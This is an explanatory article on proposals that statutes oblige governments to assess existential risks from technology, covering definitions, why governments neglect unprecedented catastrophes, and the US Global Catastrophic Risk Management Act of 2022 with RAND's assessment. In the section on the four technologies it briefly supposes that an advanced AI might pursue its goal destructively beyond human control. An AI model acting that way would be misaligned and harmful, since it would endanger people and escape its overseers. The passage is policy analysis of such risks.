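# Legal duties on governments to consider existential risks from technology

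## What the proposal is and where it came from

A legal duty to consider existential risk requires a public body, usually by statute, to assess how likely a technology is to destroy humanity or its prospects. Stronger versions also require the body to act on what it finds. Governments routinely impose similar duties for floods, epidemics and bank failures, but they have imposed very few for disasters that could end civilisation. The proposal that they should impose more dates from a 2004 book by an American judge. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge took it up in a policy brief in 2014, and a small number of statutes now include such a duty.

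### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The usual definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which counts a risk as existential if its bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, by the philosophers Beckstead and Ord (2014), puts the same idea in terms of humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone, for example, would be an existential catastrophe.

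Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers any event that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. A regional nuclear war is an example. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) cites models in which a war with 100 warheads would cool the planet enough to put two billion people at risk of starvation, though that figure may be too high. The report describes extinction from a war of that size as unlikely. The threshold for a global catastrophe is a matter of judgement. According to ScienceAlert, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) set it at the death of about a tenth of the world's population, or something comparably bad.

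Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether humanity can eventually recover, not just on how many people die. In one model that the Global Priorities Project describes, an all-out exchange of 4,000 nuclear weapons between the United States and Russia lowers temperatures by about 8°C and nobody can grow food for four or five years, though some people might survive in parts of Australia and New Zealand. The war would be the worst event in history, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors' descendants died out or lived at subsistence level for the rest of the species' existence, rather than rebuilding. Nobody knows which is likelier, and the Global Priorities Project takes no side. No event in the last few thousand years has killed more than a fifth of the world's people, so there is no precedent. Bostrom makes the same distinction with milder cases. He considers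 a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, horrible but endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

An existential catastrophe can leave billions of people alive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the examples of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and of extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Someone living shortly after such a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition based on prospects, under which an event qualifies if it sharply lowers the expected value of humanity's future. This definition suits public bodies better, because they can assess only chances in advance. But even an agency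 that knows how to estimate deaths has no settled method for estimating whether a dictatorship will last for ever. Some laws avoid the problem by naming only extinction.

### Why the proposal concerns technology

The proposal emphasises technology, although asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural plagues could also end humanity. Beckstead and Ord gave a reason for this emphasis in their chapter in the evidence volume of the British government chief scientific adviser's annual report. They argued that natural risks must be small because humanity has already lived with them for so long.

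The argument is a short piece of arithmetic. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Suppose that nature has had the same chance, *r*, of destroying them in every century. The chance of surviving *n* centuries in a row is then (1 − *r*)^*n*. With *r* at 1 in 500 and *n* at 2,000, that comes to about 1.8 per cent. People who believe the natural risk is that high must also believe that humanity's survival to date was a fluke of that order, and for still higher risks the fluke has to be larger. Beckstead and Ord ran the sum again for *Homo erectus*, a close ancestor that lasted about 1.8 million years, or 18,000 centuries. A risk of 1 in 5,000 per century would have given it a survival chance of about 2.7 per cent. (They print both results as less than 2 per cent, which is a slip in the second case. The risk would have to be about 1 in 4,600 to bring the figure down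 that far, and nothing in the argument turns on the difference.)

The reasoning assumes, as Beckstead and Ord say, that natural hazards have not changed over time. It is also open to the objection that humans could make this estimate only because they had survived. Evidence from other species is less vulnerable to this objection. The median mammalian species lasts about 2.2 million years, which implies an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 32,000 per century if the rate is constant.

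No such record exists for technologies that are only decades old. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they carried a one-in-two chance of ending humanity in each century, humanity would still have had a 57 per cent chance of reaching 2026, so its survival is almost no evidence that they are safe. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and Beckstead and Ord doubted that a species running such risks could expect to last another 500 centuries. However, a president's recollection is a poor measure of probability, and a nuclear war in 1962 might well have left survivors. The argument does not prove that technological risks are high, only that humanity's survival so far gives little reason to assume they are low.

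Beckstead and Ord are concerned only with unprecedented hazards, where a society cannot learn by trial and error because its first error may destroy it. The proposal is not an argument against technology in general. Beckstead and Ord point out that over 150 years, average income in Britain rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled, and that these gains are net of accidents and side effects.

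### The four technologies

Nuclear weapons were the first technology that could kill most or all of the world's population. Nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world, is a larger danger than blast, fire and radiation. Those would probably leave survivors even in the countries at war.

*The fossil-fuel economy* warms the planet, and the existential danger is the small chance of warming far beyond what scientists expect. *Geoengineering*, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could cool the planet quickly, for instance with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. A single country could start such a scheme, and if it suddenly stopped after a thick veil of particles was in place, the planet would warm very rapidly.

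*Synthetic biology* is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms. Natural selection limits how deadly natural diseases become, because a germ that kills its hosts too fast cannot spread. Engineering could remove that limit. In 2001 Australian researchers modifying mousepox, normally a harmless infection in mice, accidentally produced a strain that killed 60 per cent of the mice, including some that were immune to the original strain.

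*Advanced AI* means systems that can think and plan across the whole range of things people do. Whoever first controls such a system might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or the system itself might pursue its goal in a destructive way that nobody foresaw. When Beckstead and Ord wrote, general AI existed only in what they called very primitive forms, though it has since advanced beyond that. Expert opinion was split. In a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the median respondent gave an 8 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, but only 29 replied. A panel of leading researchers in 2009 had been sceptical of any large-scale loss of control. Beckstead and Ord had limited confidence in both results, and concluded that governments could not rule out the risk and should investigate it.

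### From Posner's book to the 2014 brief

Richard Posner was a judge on the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and a founder of the law-and-economics movement, which often warned against regulation. It was therefore surprising that his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) argued for a good deal of new government activity. Posner defined catastrophe so narrowly that even a pandemic that killed 20 to 40 million people, like the influenza of 1918, did not qualify, as Jonathan Wiener (2005) notes in a review of the book. Posner concentrated on four dangers: a large asteroid, abrupt climate change, an attack with an engineered pathogen, and a particle accelerator accident that would convert the Earth into a small lump of exotic matter. The book also mentions superintelligent machines, but Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, reports that Posner set them aside as needing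 decades of further science.

Posner wanted catastrophic-risk reviews of new scientific projects, a tax on greenhouse gases, better asteroid detection, and international agencies for the environment and for bioweapons. He also wanted a "science court" of experts to examine dangerous government research, and a federal board with the power to forbid any research that posed an "undue risk" to human survival. In *Risky Business*, Rosen (2004) thought that few of these ideas had a realistic chance in America, because disagreements about risk are disagreements about values, which have to be settled through politics rather than by experts. Parson was persuaded that the dangers were real and neglected, but thought the book's cost-benefit reasoning could establish only that governments should do more, not what more they should do.

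Wiener pointed out that the number of conceivable catastrophes grows without limit as the probability one is willing to consider approaches zero. Precautions can also backfire, as when an attempt to deflect an asteroid breaks it into several pieces that are more likely to hit. No agency could therefore carry out an instruction to consider every possible catastrophe. The legislature has to either name the risks or say who will choose them.

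The proposal took something like its present form in September 2014 in *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. Its seven signatories, who included Bostrom, Beckstead and Ord, came from several Oxford groups and from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They quoted Posner's account of a smallpox attack at length, and listed synthetic biology, geoengineering, artificial general intelligence and distributed manufacturing as new dangers. The last of these meant 3D printing and its possible successors, which might let people make weapons at home. Beckstead and Ord left it out of their chapter of the same year.

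The signatories used nuclear weapons as their precedent. Only six years passed between Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt and the bombing of Hiroshima, so a government that waits for a technology to arrive may act too late. Nuclear bombs require rare and controllable materials, uranium-235 or plutonium-239, while the newer technologies might spread to small states or terrorist groups. The signatories also explained why governments neglect such risks and put a money value on insuring against them. They based the probability on a 2008 survey in Oxford, whose participants put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by technology within a century at more than 10 per cent. The participants were attending a conference on global risks, so they were probably more worried than most people.

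The brief recommended that governments deal with these risks as one class, because they call for similar methods of assessment and often similar precautions. Four of its suggestions matter most for what came later. Governments could include unprecedented technological risks in their risk registers, the ranked lists of emergencies they plan for. They could commission an independent review modelled on the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. A public body could oversee state funding of research in the most dangerous fields; the signatories had in mind the Dutch scientists who had recently made a strain of bird flu that could travel through the air. Scientists and engineers could also have an official contact point for reporting safety concerns anonymously, much like an anti-terrorism hotline but with the expertise to handle accidents and side effects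 as well as malice. The brief also suggested compulsory insurance for risky laboratories and a central database of researchers in dangerous fields.

The brief mostly listed policies that governments "could" adopt, and a government that adopted one of them might drop it after the next election. A mandate uses "shall" instead, as later drafts do. For instance, LawAI's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) offers wording for a presidential order under which the White House office that reviews federal regulations "shall convene" a working group to begin a government-wide assessment of catastrophic risks, including AI and bioengineering.

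### Three kinds of duty

Mandates differ in how much they demand, and three kinds cover nearly all the cases.

- A *duty to assess* obliges a public body to study a risk and report on it. A United States law of 2022 orders the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks.
- A *duty to respond* obliges a government to answer an assessment publicly, with a plan or with its reasons for having none. British ministers must reply in Parliament to the yearly progress reports of the Climate Change Committee, an independent adviser.
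- A *duty to control* obliges a public body to permit, limit or forbid the activity that creates the risk. The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a power reactor may run.

One statute can impose all three duties, but some are easier to enact than others. A duty to assess costs little and offends almost nobody. A duty to control can stop a laboratory or a company from doing what it wants, which is why Rosen found Posner's idea of a board with veto power fanciful. In the 2014 brief, the risk registers and the independent review fall under assessment, and the body overseeing dangerous research comes close to control. The anonymous contact point could provide information for either. The brief contains no duty to respond, so a government could have commissioned the proposed Stern-style review without acting on its findings.

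## Why public bodies overlook disasters that have never happened

A law that tells governments to consider existential risks is worth passing only if something now keeps them from doing so. Officials generally care about such risks, but in 2014 Beckstead and Ord, and the Future of Humanity Institute, gave reasons why governments might still overlook them. Most of these reasons concern the position of a minister or civil servant: who pays, who benefits, and whether anyone will notice. The case rested largely on argument, and when psychologists and political scientists tested parts of it, their evidence did not support all of them.

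### Protection that every country can leave to others

Reducing the risk of extinction is a global public good, because a country that pays for it cannot keep other countries from benefiting. All eight billion people benefit, but a finance minister can usually count only the benefit to the country's own citizens. The Future of Humanity Institute valued insurance against technological catastrophe at $200 billion a year or more to the world. By the same reckoning, a country with 3 per cent of world output would receive about $6 billion of that. If removing the risk cost $10 billion a year, the world would gain twenty times the outlay, but a country that acted alone would lose money. The true sums may be very different, but a country that pays the full cost will still receive only its own share of the benefit.

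The problem is worse for some technologies because a single country that refuses to cooperate could endanger everyone. A minister who bans dangerous research at home may therefore give up that research without averting the danger.

Free-riding may also undermine expert advice. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models a group whose members all contribute to a shared harm, as countries do when they emit greenhouse gases. An expert who cares about the whole group's welfare tells them how bad the damage will be, but they cannot check the claim. When the group is large or the damage fairly mild, the members learn nothing from the expert and act on their prior beliefs. Intuitively, the expert wants each member to do less harm than that member would choose, and so has a motive to exaggerate, which the members know. The result is theoretical and depends on the advice being impossible to verify, but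 forecasts of unprecedented events come close to meeting that condition.

### No past event to learn from

Governments learn about most dangers from accidents. After a flood, they hold an inquiry, raise the flood wall and budget for its maintenance. A disaster that has never happened prompts no such response, and nobody would be left to learn from one that ended humanity.

The lack of a precedent makes a risk harder to notice. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall similar ones, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* pairs this heuristic with unrealistic optimism, the belief that serious risks apply mainly to other people. The lack of a precedent also makes it harder for governments to agree. Governments protecting a public good have to agree on how large the risk is before they can share the cost,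 and they have no record of past disasters to settle the question. In a market, by contrast, a few speculators who take an odd possibility seriously can move the price, even if nobody else has thought about it.

An official who notices such a risk has a personal reason to keep quiet. If a danger has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening, someone who warns of it will look foolish 99 times in a hundred, even if the estimate was right. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, found this reluctance across ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. In one experiment, they told half the participants that their names would be public if they issued a warning, and promised the other half anonymity. On a seven-point scale, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, and worry about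 blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90. The difference in willingness is moderate, but it supports the 2014 brief's suggestion of an anonymous contact point for scientists.

Jonathan Wiener, the legal scholar who reviewed Posner's book, later called the wider problem the "tragedy of the uncommons". In a tragedy of the commons, many people share a resource and each has reason to take too much of it, as when fishing fleets empty a sea. According to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, CSER's summary of a public lecture that Wiener gave for the Cambridge centre, societies can overcome such tragedies if they learn from experience to act together. Fishing fleets, for example, can see their catch fall a little every year. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes a different failure, in which people misjudge and mismanage catastrophes because they are rare and nobody can recall an example. Sympathy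 also fades as the number of victims grows, an effect that Wiener calls mass numbing. The law deters too little as well, because a company has no reason to fear paying damages after a disaster that would destroy it, and perhaps the courts too.

Short-termism is a different problem. A short-termist minister may know that a pension fund will run dry in thirty years and still leave the matter to a successor. A longer term of office would help in that case. It would help much less with an uncommons risk, because an official with forty years in the post would still never have seen an engineered pandemic. An uncommons risk can also be near, since a nuclear war could begin this year, while today's governments are still in office.

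Wiener also argued that the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty, is the best reason for taking precautions. Most uncertain risks still allow the trial and error that Beckstead and Ord ruled out for unprecedented hazards.

Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that people want protection only from what has already happened to them. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports research which found that American voters opposed this spending because they did not know or misunderstood the benefits of preparing, not because they lacked experience of disasters. However, even Americans who have never lived through a hurricane have seen one on television. A precedent may matter to a society even if first-hand experience matters little to its members, and studies of floods and storms cannot separate the two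 effects.

### Costs that a few people feel and benefits that nobody sees

Regulation of dangerous technology places heavy burdens on a small number of firms, laboratories and regulators, and benefits everyone else slightly. If risky laboratories had to buy insurance, as the 2014 brief proposes, each would know its premium and have a reason to complain about it. Billions of people would benefit, but hardly any of them would write to a legislator to ask for a small reduction in the chance of a plague. Ministers would therefore hear mostly from the laboratories. Even if the rule worked, they could not point to the disaster it had prevented.

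The best-known evidence that politicians get no credit for prevention comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined US county records of federal spending, storm and flood damage, and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They then compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better when it had spent more there.

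Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the president's party's share of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly below zero. The government also favoured relief in its budget, spending an average of $3.05 billion a year on it between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness.

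Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the neglected spending was worth. A 1 per cent rise in preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was associated with about 0.105 per cent less damage in the current one. Average damage was $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49 million, while the extra spending came to $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single cycle, and about $15 in all once they added later cycles and allowed for interest and wear. Other writers often repeat the $15 figure without its wide margin of error. The standard error implies that the one-cycle saving could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, though even the low end exceeds the amount spent. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project may prevent less damage per dollar.

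Voters' impatience did not explain the data well. They ignored preparedness projects even when these began and ended within one presidential term, and it made little difference whether the spending fell in the last year or the last three. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals. Relief that went to communities, such as funds for clearing debris, earned no more votes than flood defences. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, seems to have learned that voters reward relief to individuals. Its officials in Oakland told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief grew partly out of criticism that focused on failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

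Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the usual conclusion that voters do not want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69 per cent put prevention ahead of relief while 20 per cent chose relief. They also described to respondents governors seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on one or the other. Extra spending on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. In actual referendums since 1990, voters passed nine of the eleven disaster-prevention measures put to them by state legislatures, or 82 per cent, against 75 per cent of all such referendums. One more defeat would have put prevention slightly behind, so these results show at most that prevention is not unpopular.

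The two studies can be reconciled, because the survey respondents saw the governor's record on prevention, while most voters in a presidential election had no such record in front of them. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not hear about prevention, and they cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. A politician who believes that will not bother to publicise a flood defence. Their sample was not random, and people may be more generous in a survey than at the polls. Still, if voters fail to reward prevention because they do not hear about it, rather than because they do not value it, a government can do something about the problem.

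The benefits of preventing extinction are harder to see than those of preventing floods. A flood defence gets tested every few years, and when it holds, people can see the dry streets behind it. If a laboratory rule prevented an engineered plague, people would have no visible evidence that it had worked.

### People who have no vote yet

Many people who would benefit from avoiding an existential catastrophe have not been born, so they cannot vote. The Future of Humanity Institute said that short election cycles also give politicians little reason to act for them. Present voters might act on their behalf, but only if those voters care about the long future, and most do not seem to think about it by default.

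In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to test how people judge human extinction. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Someone who counts deaths will pick the first difference, while someone who thinks mainly of the lost future will pick the second, because humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its people but not from extinction. In the main British sample, only 23 per cent of those who had given that ranking picked the second.

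Other participants answered altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, the future would have no war, crime or sadness as long as humanity survived. The table gives the percentage who judged that the step to total loss was worse.

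| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| A very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

A short reminder about the long term roughly doubled the minority in both countries, though the American result for sterility could be due to chance. Many of the original answers were therefore probably not firmly held. But half the British participants and most of the Americans still kept their view, and they are not necessarily mistaken. Someone who believes that people who never exist lose nothing can consistently regard the deaths of the living as almost all of the harm.

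Schubert and colleagues thought that these attitudes could partly explain why societies spend so little on existential risk. But the attitudes explain at most why extinction receives no special treatment. The same participants considered catastrophes that would kill 80 per cent of humanity dreadful, so their attitudes do not explain why governments neglect those too.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese people for the chance that humanity would die out within about a century. The median answer was 5 per cent among Americans and 15 per cent among Chinese people. Among Americans, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when the researchers asked another group of Americans to rank it against seven ordinary concerns,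 it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

Information did not change this ranking. Coleman and colleagues had some participants first consider a risk to a single city of a million people, to make the larger stakes of extinction stand out. Those participants said extinction should become the top priority at a 9.5 per cent chance, rather than 20 per cent, but they gave it no more weight relative to health care or schools. Another group spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. They also gave extinction no more weight, and their median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people without the training.

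These answers also complicate Wiener's claim that rare catastrophes, unlike most risks, worry experts more than the public. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk whose median estimate for the century was 6 per cent, almost the same as the American public's. People are bad at estimating small probabilities, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. But if the figures are even roughly right, the public and the specialists disagree more about what to do than about the size of the danger. Religion may explain some of that disagreement. DW reported on six pilot studies of 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, and a further study of 1,409, which linked the belief that the end of the world is in God's hands to an unwillingness to pay for preventing global risks.

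### Risks that no department owns

Even a government that wanted to act would have to assign the job to a particular body. The health ministry prepares for natural outbreaks and the defence ministry for biological attack. A research council funds the laboratories, and the business ministry is responsible for the biotechnology firms. An engineered pandemic concerns all four, but each can reasonably regard preparing for one as mainly another's job. Any that took it on would have to spend money it needed for the tasks on which ministers will judge it.

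Dividing a risk between departments does not by itself cause governments to neglect it. To add up American preparedness spending, Healy and Malhotra had to search programmes in the departments of agriculture, defence, the interior, justice and homeland security, as well as FEMA. Three separate bodies paid for flood protection alone, but each had a budget line with floods in its title, and regular floods gave it a reason to continue.

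When no one is responsible for a risk, there is usually no routine for considering it either. Civil servants work through a calendar of budgets, inspections and reviews, and a danger that appears on none of their forms does not come up. A risk register is one such form, though it can hide an extreme event if its scoring scale stops too low. The effect of a missing routine is harder to measure than voters' attitudes, because there are no records of meetings that were never held.

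### Whether governments overreact instead

There is a respectable case that governments give rare dangers too much attention. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term *probability neglect* for people's tendency, when a danger frightens them, to think about how bad it would be and hardly at all about how likely it is. They will pay nearly as much to remove a one-in-a-million risk as a one-in-a-thousand risk, and will vote for politicians who do the same. If the public responds this way to terrible possibilities, a law requiring officials to study the worst ones could lead to waste or, worse, to harmful decisions made in a panic.

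Terrorism is the standard example. After the September 2001 attacks, the American government greatly expanded a programme of grants to fire services, mostly to prepare for terrorism. By Healy and Malhotra's figures, the grants came to about $3 for every American in the three years before the 2004 election. Over the same period, spending on preparedness for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes fell from $1.59 a person to $0.53. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. A 2004 Cato Institute article argued that anything that increased fear of terrorists gave them what they wanted. It also called the anxiety about high-technology weapons strange, because the 2001 anthrax attacks had killed only a few people and the September attacks had been low-tech. Those attacks are fair evidence about the weapons of 2001, but they provide little evidence about a pathogen that nobody has made yet.

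*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2009) describes how the availability heuristic can lead people to demand protection from a risk when examples come readily to mind, and to demand none when no examples do. RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Of these, only a pandemic has killed large numbers of Americans in recent memory, and climate change is the only other one whose early effects they can see for themselves.

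Even a vivid recent disaster may not keep the public worried, as the pandemic showed. Science & Enterprise (2022) reported that 76 per cent of US adults called infectious disease a major threat in March 2020, but only 57 per cent did two years later, while the pandemic was still going on. Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* (2025) found that by 2025 concern about infectious disease had declined across the countries surveyed, while terrorism remained among the leading fears, even though Covid-19 had killed far more people. Fear of terrorism may last because it involves human enemies, because smaller attacks renew the memory of large ones, or because permanent agencies work on it, but the polls do not show which of these explanations is right.

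Imagined disasters do not seem to frighten people into overspending, which weakens the objection. Films have made killer asteroids and hostile machines vivid, yet the public puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still ranks it below law and order. Overspending out of fear is more likely after a near miss, such as a laboratory escape that kills a few thousand people, when ministers would have to act quickly. An existing assessment would at least give them an estimate of the probability, which frightened people overlook.

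### Which causes a law could remove

A statute can most easily address the lack of an owner and the lack of a routine, because it can name a responsible official and set a deadline. A department that had no reason to raise the subject then has to report on it. A statute may also reduce the fear of blame, since nobody can fairly call an official alarmist for writing a report that the law requires. Caviola and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to warn when others would hold them responsible for the judgement. Officials should therefore find it easier to warn in a report that several agencies sign, though the study did not test this.

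Publicity is a less certain benefit. If Gilens and colleagues are right that voters reward prevention when they know about it, publishing an assessment and the government's response could bring ministers some credit. But their respondents were thinking of storms and epidemics, and Coleman and colleagues could not get people to give preventing extinction a higher priority, even right after teaching them to reason about it. A mandate that relied on public pressure for enforcement would probably fail.

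Weak incentives would remain after a law was passed. The laboratories and firms that would pay for a restriction could lobby against it as easily after an assessment as before, and could also lobby to weaken the mandate itself. Future generations would still have no votes, even if a legislature appointed someone to speak for them. A national law can do even less about free-riding between states, because one parliament cannot bind another country. In the earlier example, removing the risk costs the country $10 billion a year and returns $6 billion to it. An excellent assessment would help the finance minister understand the problem, but the country would still lose $4 billion by solving it alone.

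## The United States: a law ordering an assessment of human extinction

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 orders two officials to assess the risk of global catastrophe, including human extinction, and to report to Congress every ten years. They are the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Administrator of FEMA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Congress passed the Act as a small part of that year's defence authorisation law, and it became law on 23 December 2022. The Act gives the two officials almost no power to deal with these risks, and four years later there is no public sign that Congress has received the report.

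### What the Act requires

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A permanent world dictatorship would not qualify. It would probably fall under global catastrophic risk, which covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

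The Act's definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" oddly includes any threat that could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, without requiring the damage to be global. A cyberattack that destroyed only the American power grid could therefore qualify. The Act gives six examples: severe pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies. These examples partly answer Wiener's objection that no agency can consider every conceivable catastrophe, but the report must also contain a comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones.

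The Secretary and the Administrator must coordinate the assessment with senior representatives of sixteen departments, agencies and offices, including the national security adviser, the departments of defence, energy and health, the FBI, NASA and the National Science Foundation. This would at least involve all the departments concerned with an engineered pandemic, a risk that each might otherwise leave to the others.

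The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and the next is due ten years later. It goes to four congressional committees, two in each chamber. It must contain expert estimates of the cumulative risk from all the threats together over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. The officials must also analyse the most worrying threats one by one, with the same separate estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible". That exception doesn't apply to the cumulative estimate. They must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years, in words and numbers, and explain what makes the risk hard to assess.

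The Secretary must also add an annex to each of the federal government's interagency disaster response plans, setting out a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophic incident. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments are largely inoperable, and the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much. Within a year of the annex, FEMA must lead a national exercise to test the strategy, and within another year the Secretary must report to Congress on how it went. But the Act sets no deadline for the annex, so the exercise and report have no fixed dates either.

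The annex covers relief for survivors. It could save many lives after a regional nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, but it would not prevent either, and it could not help after human extinction. The Act therefore requires the government to assess the risks and plan for survivors, but not to respond to the assessment's findings or control any dangerous activity.

### What the change from the Senate bill cost

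Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the original bill, S. 4488, in June 2022. It would have given the work to the White House. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022), in a report also titled *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, the President would have had 90 days to set up an interagency committee, co-chaired by a senior representative of the President and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience. The President would also have had to submit the required report to Congress.

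The enacted law makes the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for the report and does not create an interagency committee. Under the U.S. Code, the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The Secretary can therefore ask the Pentagon how likely nuclear war is but cannot make it answer. Someone who speaks for the President has a better chance of getting an answer, because the Secretary of Defense works for the President. This matters most for nuclear war and biological attack, where other departments hold much of the relevant information.

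Congress dropped other provisions before enacting the bill. The committee proposed in the Senate bill included the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve, but neither is on the Act's list of officials to consult. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as introduced, included a review of intelligence collection and early-warning systems, which the enacted text omits. It also gave the President one year to produce the strategy for civilians. The Senate committee's version required a second report on whether the government could keep working through a global catastrophe, which Congress also dropped. Both Senate versions required the main report to be unclassified, with any secret material kept separate, but the Act does not require publication.

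Giving the job to Homeland Security had advantages. The department has permanent staff, FEMA already writes emergency plans, and a new President can easily neglect a White House committee that a predecessor set up. The Senate's version would not have obliged anyone to act on the findings either. It is unclear why Congress made the change. The Senate committee's report, published only ten days before the Act became law, still describes the White House version.

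Neither the Senate bill nor the Act authorised funds for the work. The Congressional Budget Office said it had not estimated what the Senate bill would cost agencies to carry out.

### What RAND found

Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for the department. RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October, about ten months after the statutory deadline. The study, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers the Act's six examples, with AI representing emerging technologies and synthetic biology included under pandemics.

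The researchers reviewed published work and used no classified material. Their search covered articles from January 2013 to September 2023. One of the main databases returned 251 articles on severe climate change, 88 on AI and 16 on supervolcanoes. The closing date matters little for volcanoes, but the AI chapter draws on research that predates all of today's leading systems. The next report is not due until December 2033, and a ten-year cycle is too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

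For each hazard, Willis and colleagues considered four kinds of consequence:

- *Mortality* is the rough number of deaths, on a scale from millions or fewer to billions or more.
- *Ecosystem instability* is damage to the natural systems that people depend on.
- *Societal instability* is the disruption of economies and governments.
- *Reduced human capability* is a loss of well-being in a broad sense, such as people's health or their control over their surroundings.

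They argued that deaths alone are a poor test, because an event that killed relatively few people could still bring civil society to a halt. The broader test also let them avoid taking sides on ethics. They set out the utilitarian case for giving extinction a very high priority and the objection that this could sacrifice people alive today. They then looked for a method both sides could accept.

Their main findings were as follows.

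| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; no figure | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | City-sized damage (30 m object) about every 100 years; country-sized (300 m) every 100,000 years; global (3,000 m) every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
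| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80 per cent | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; over 4°C, less than 1 per cent | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Increasing |
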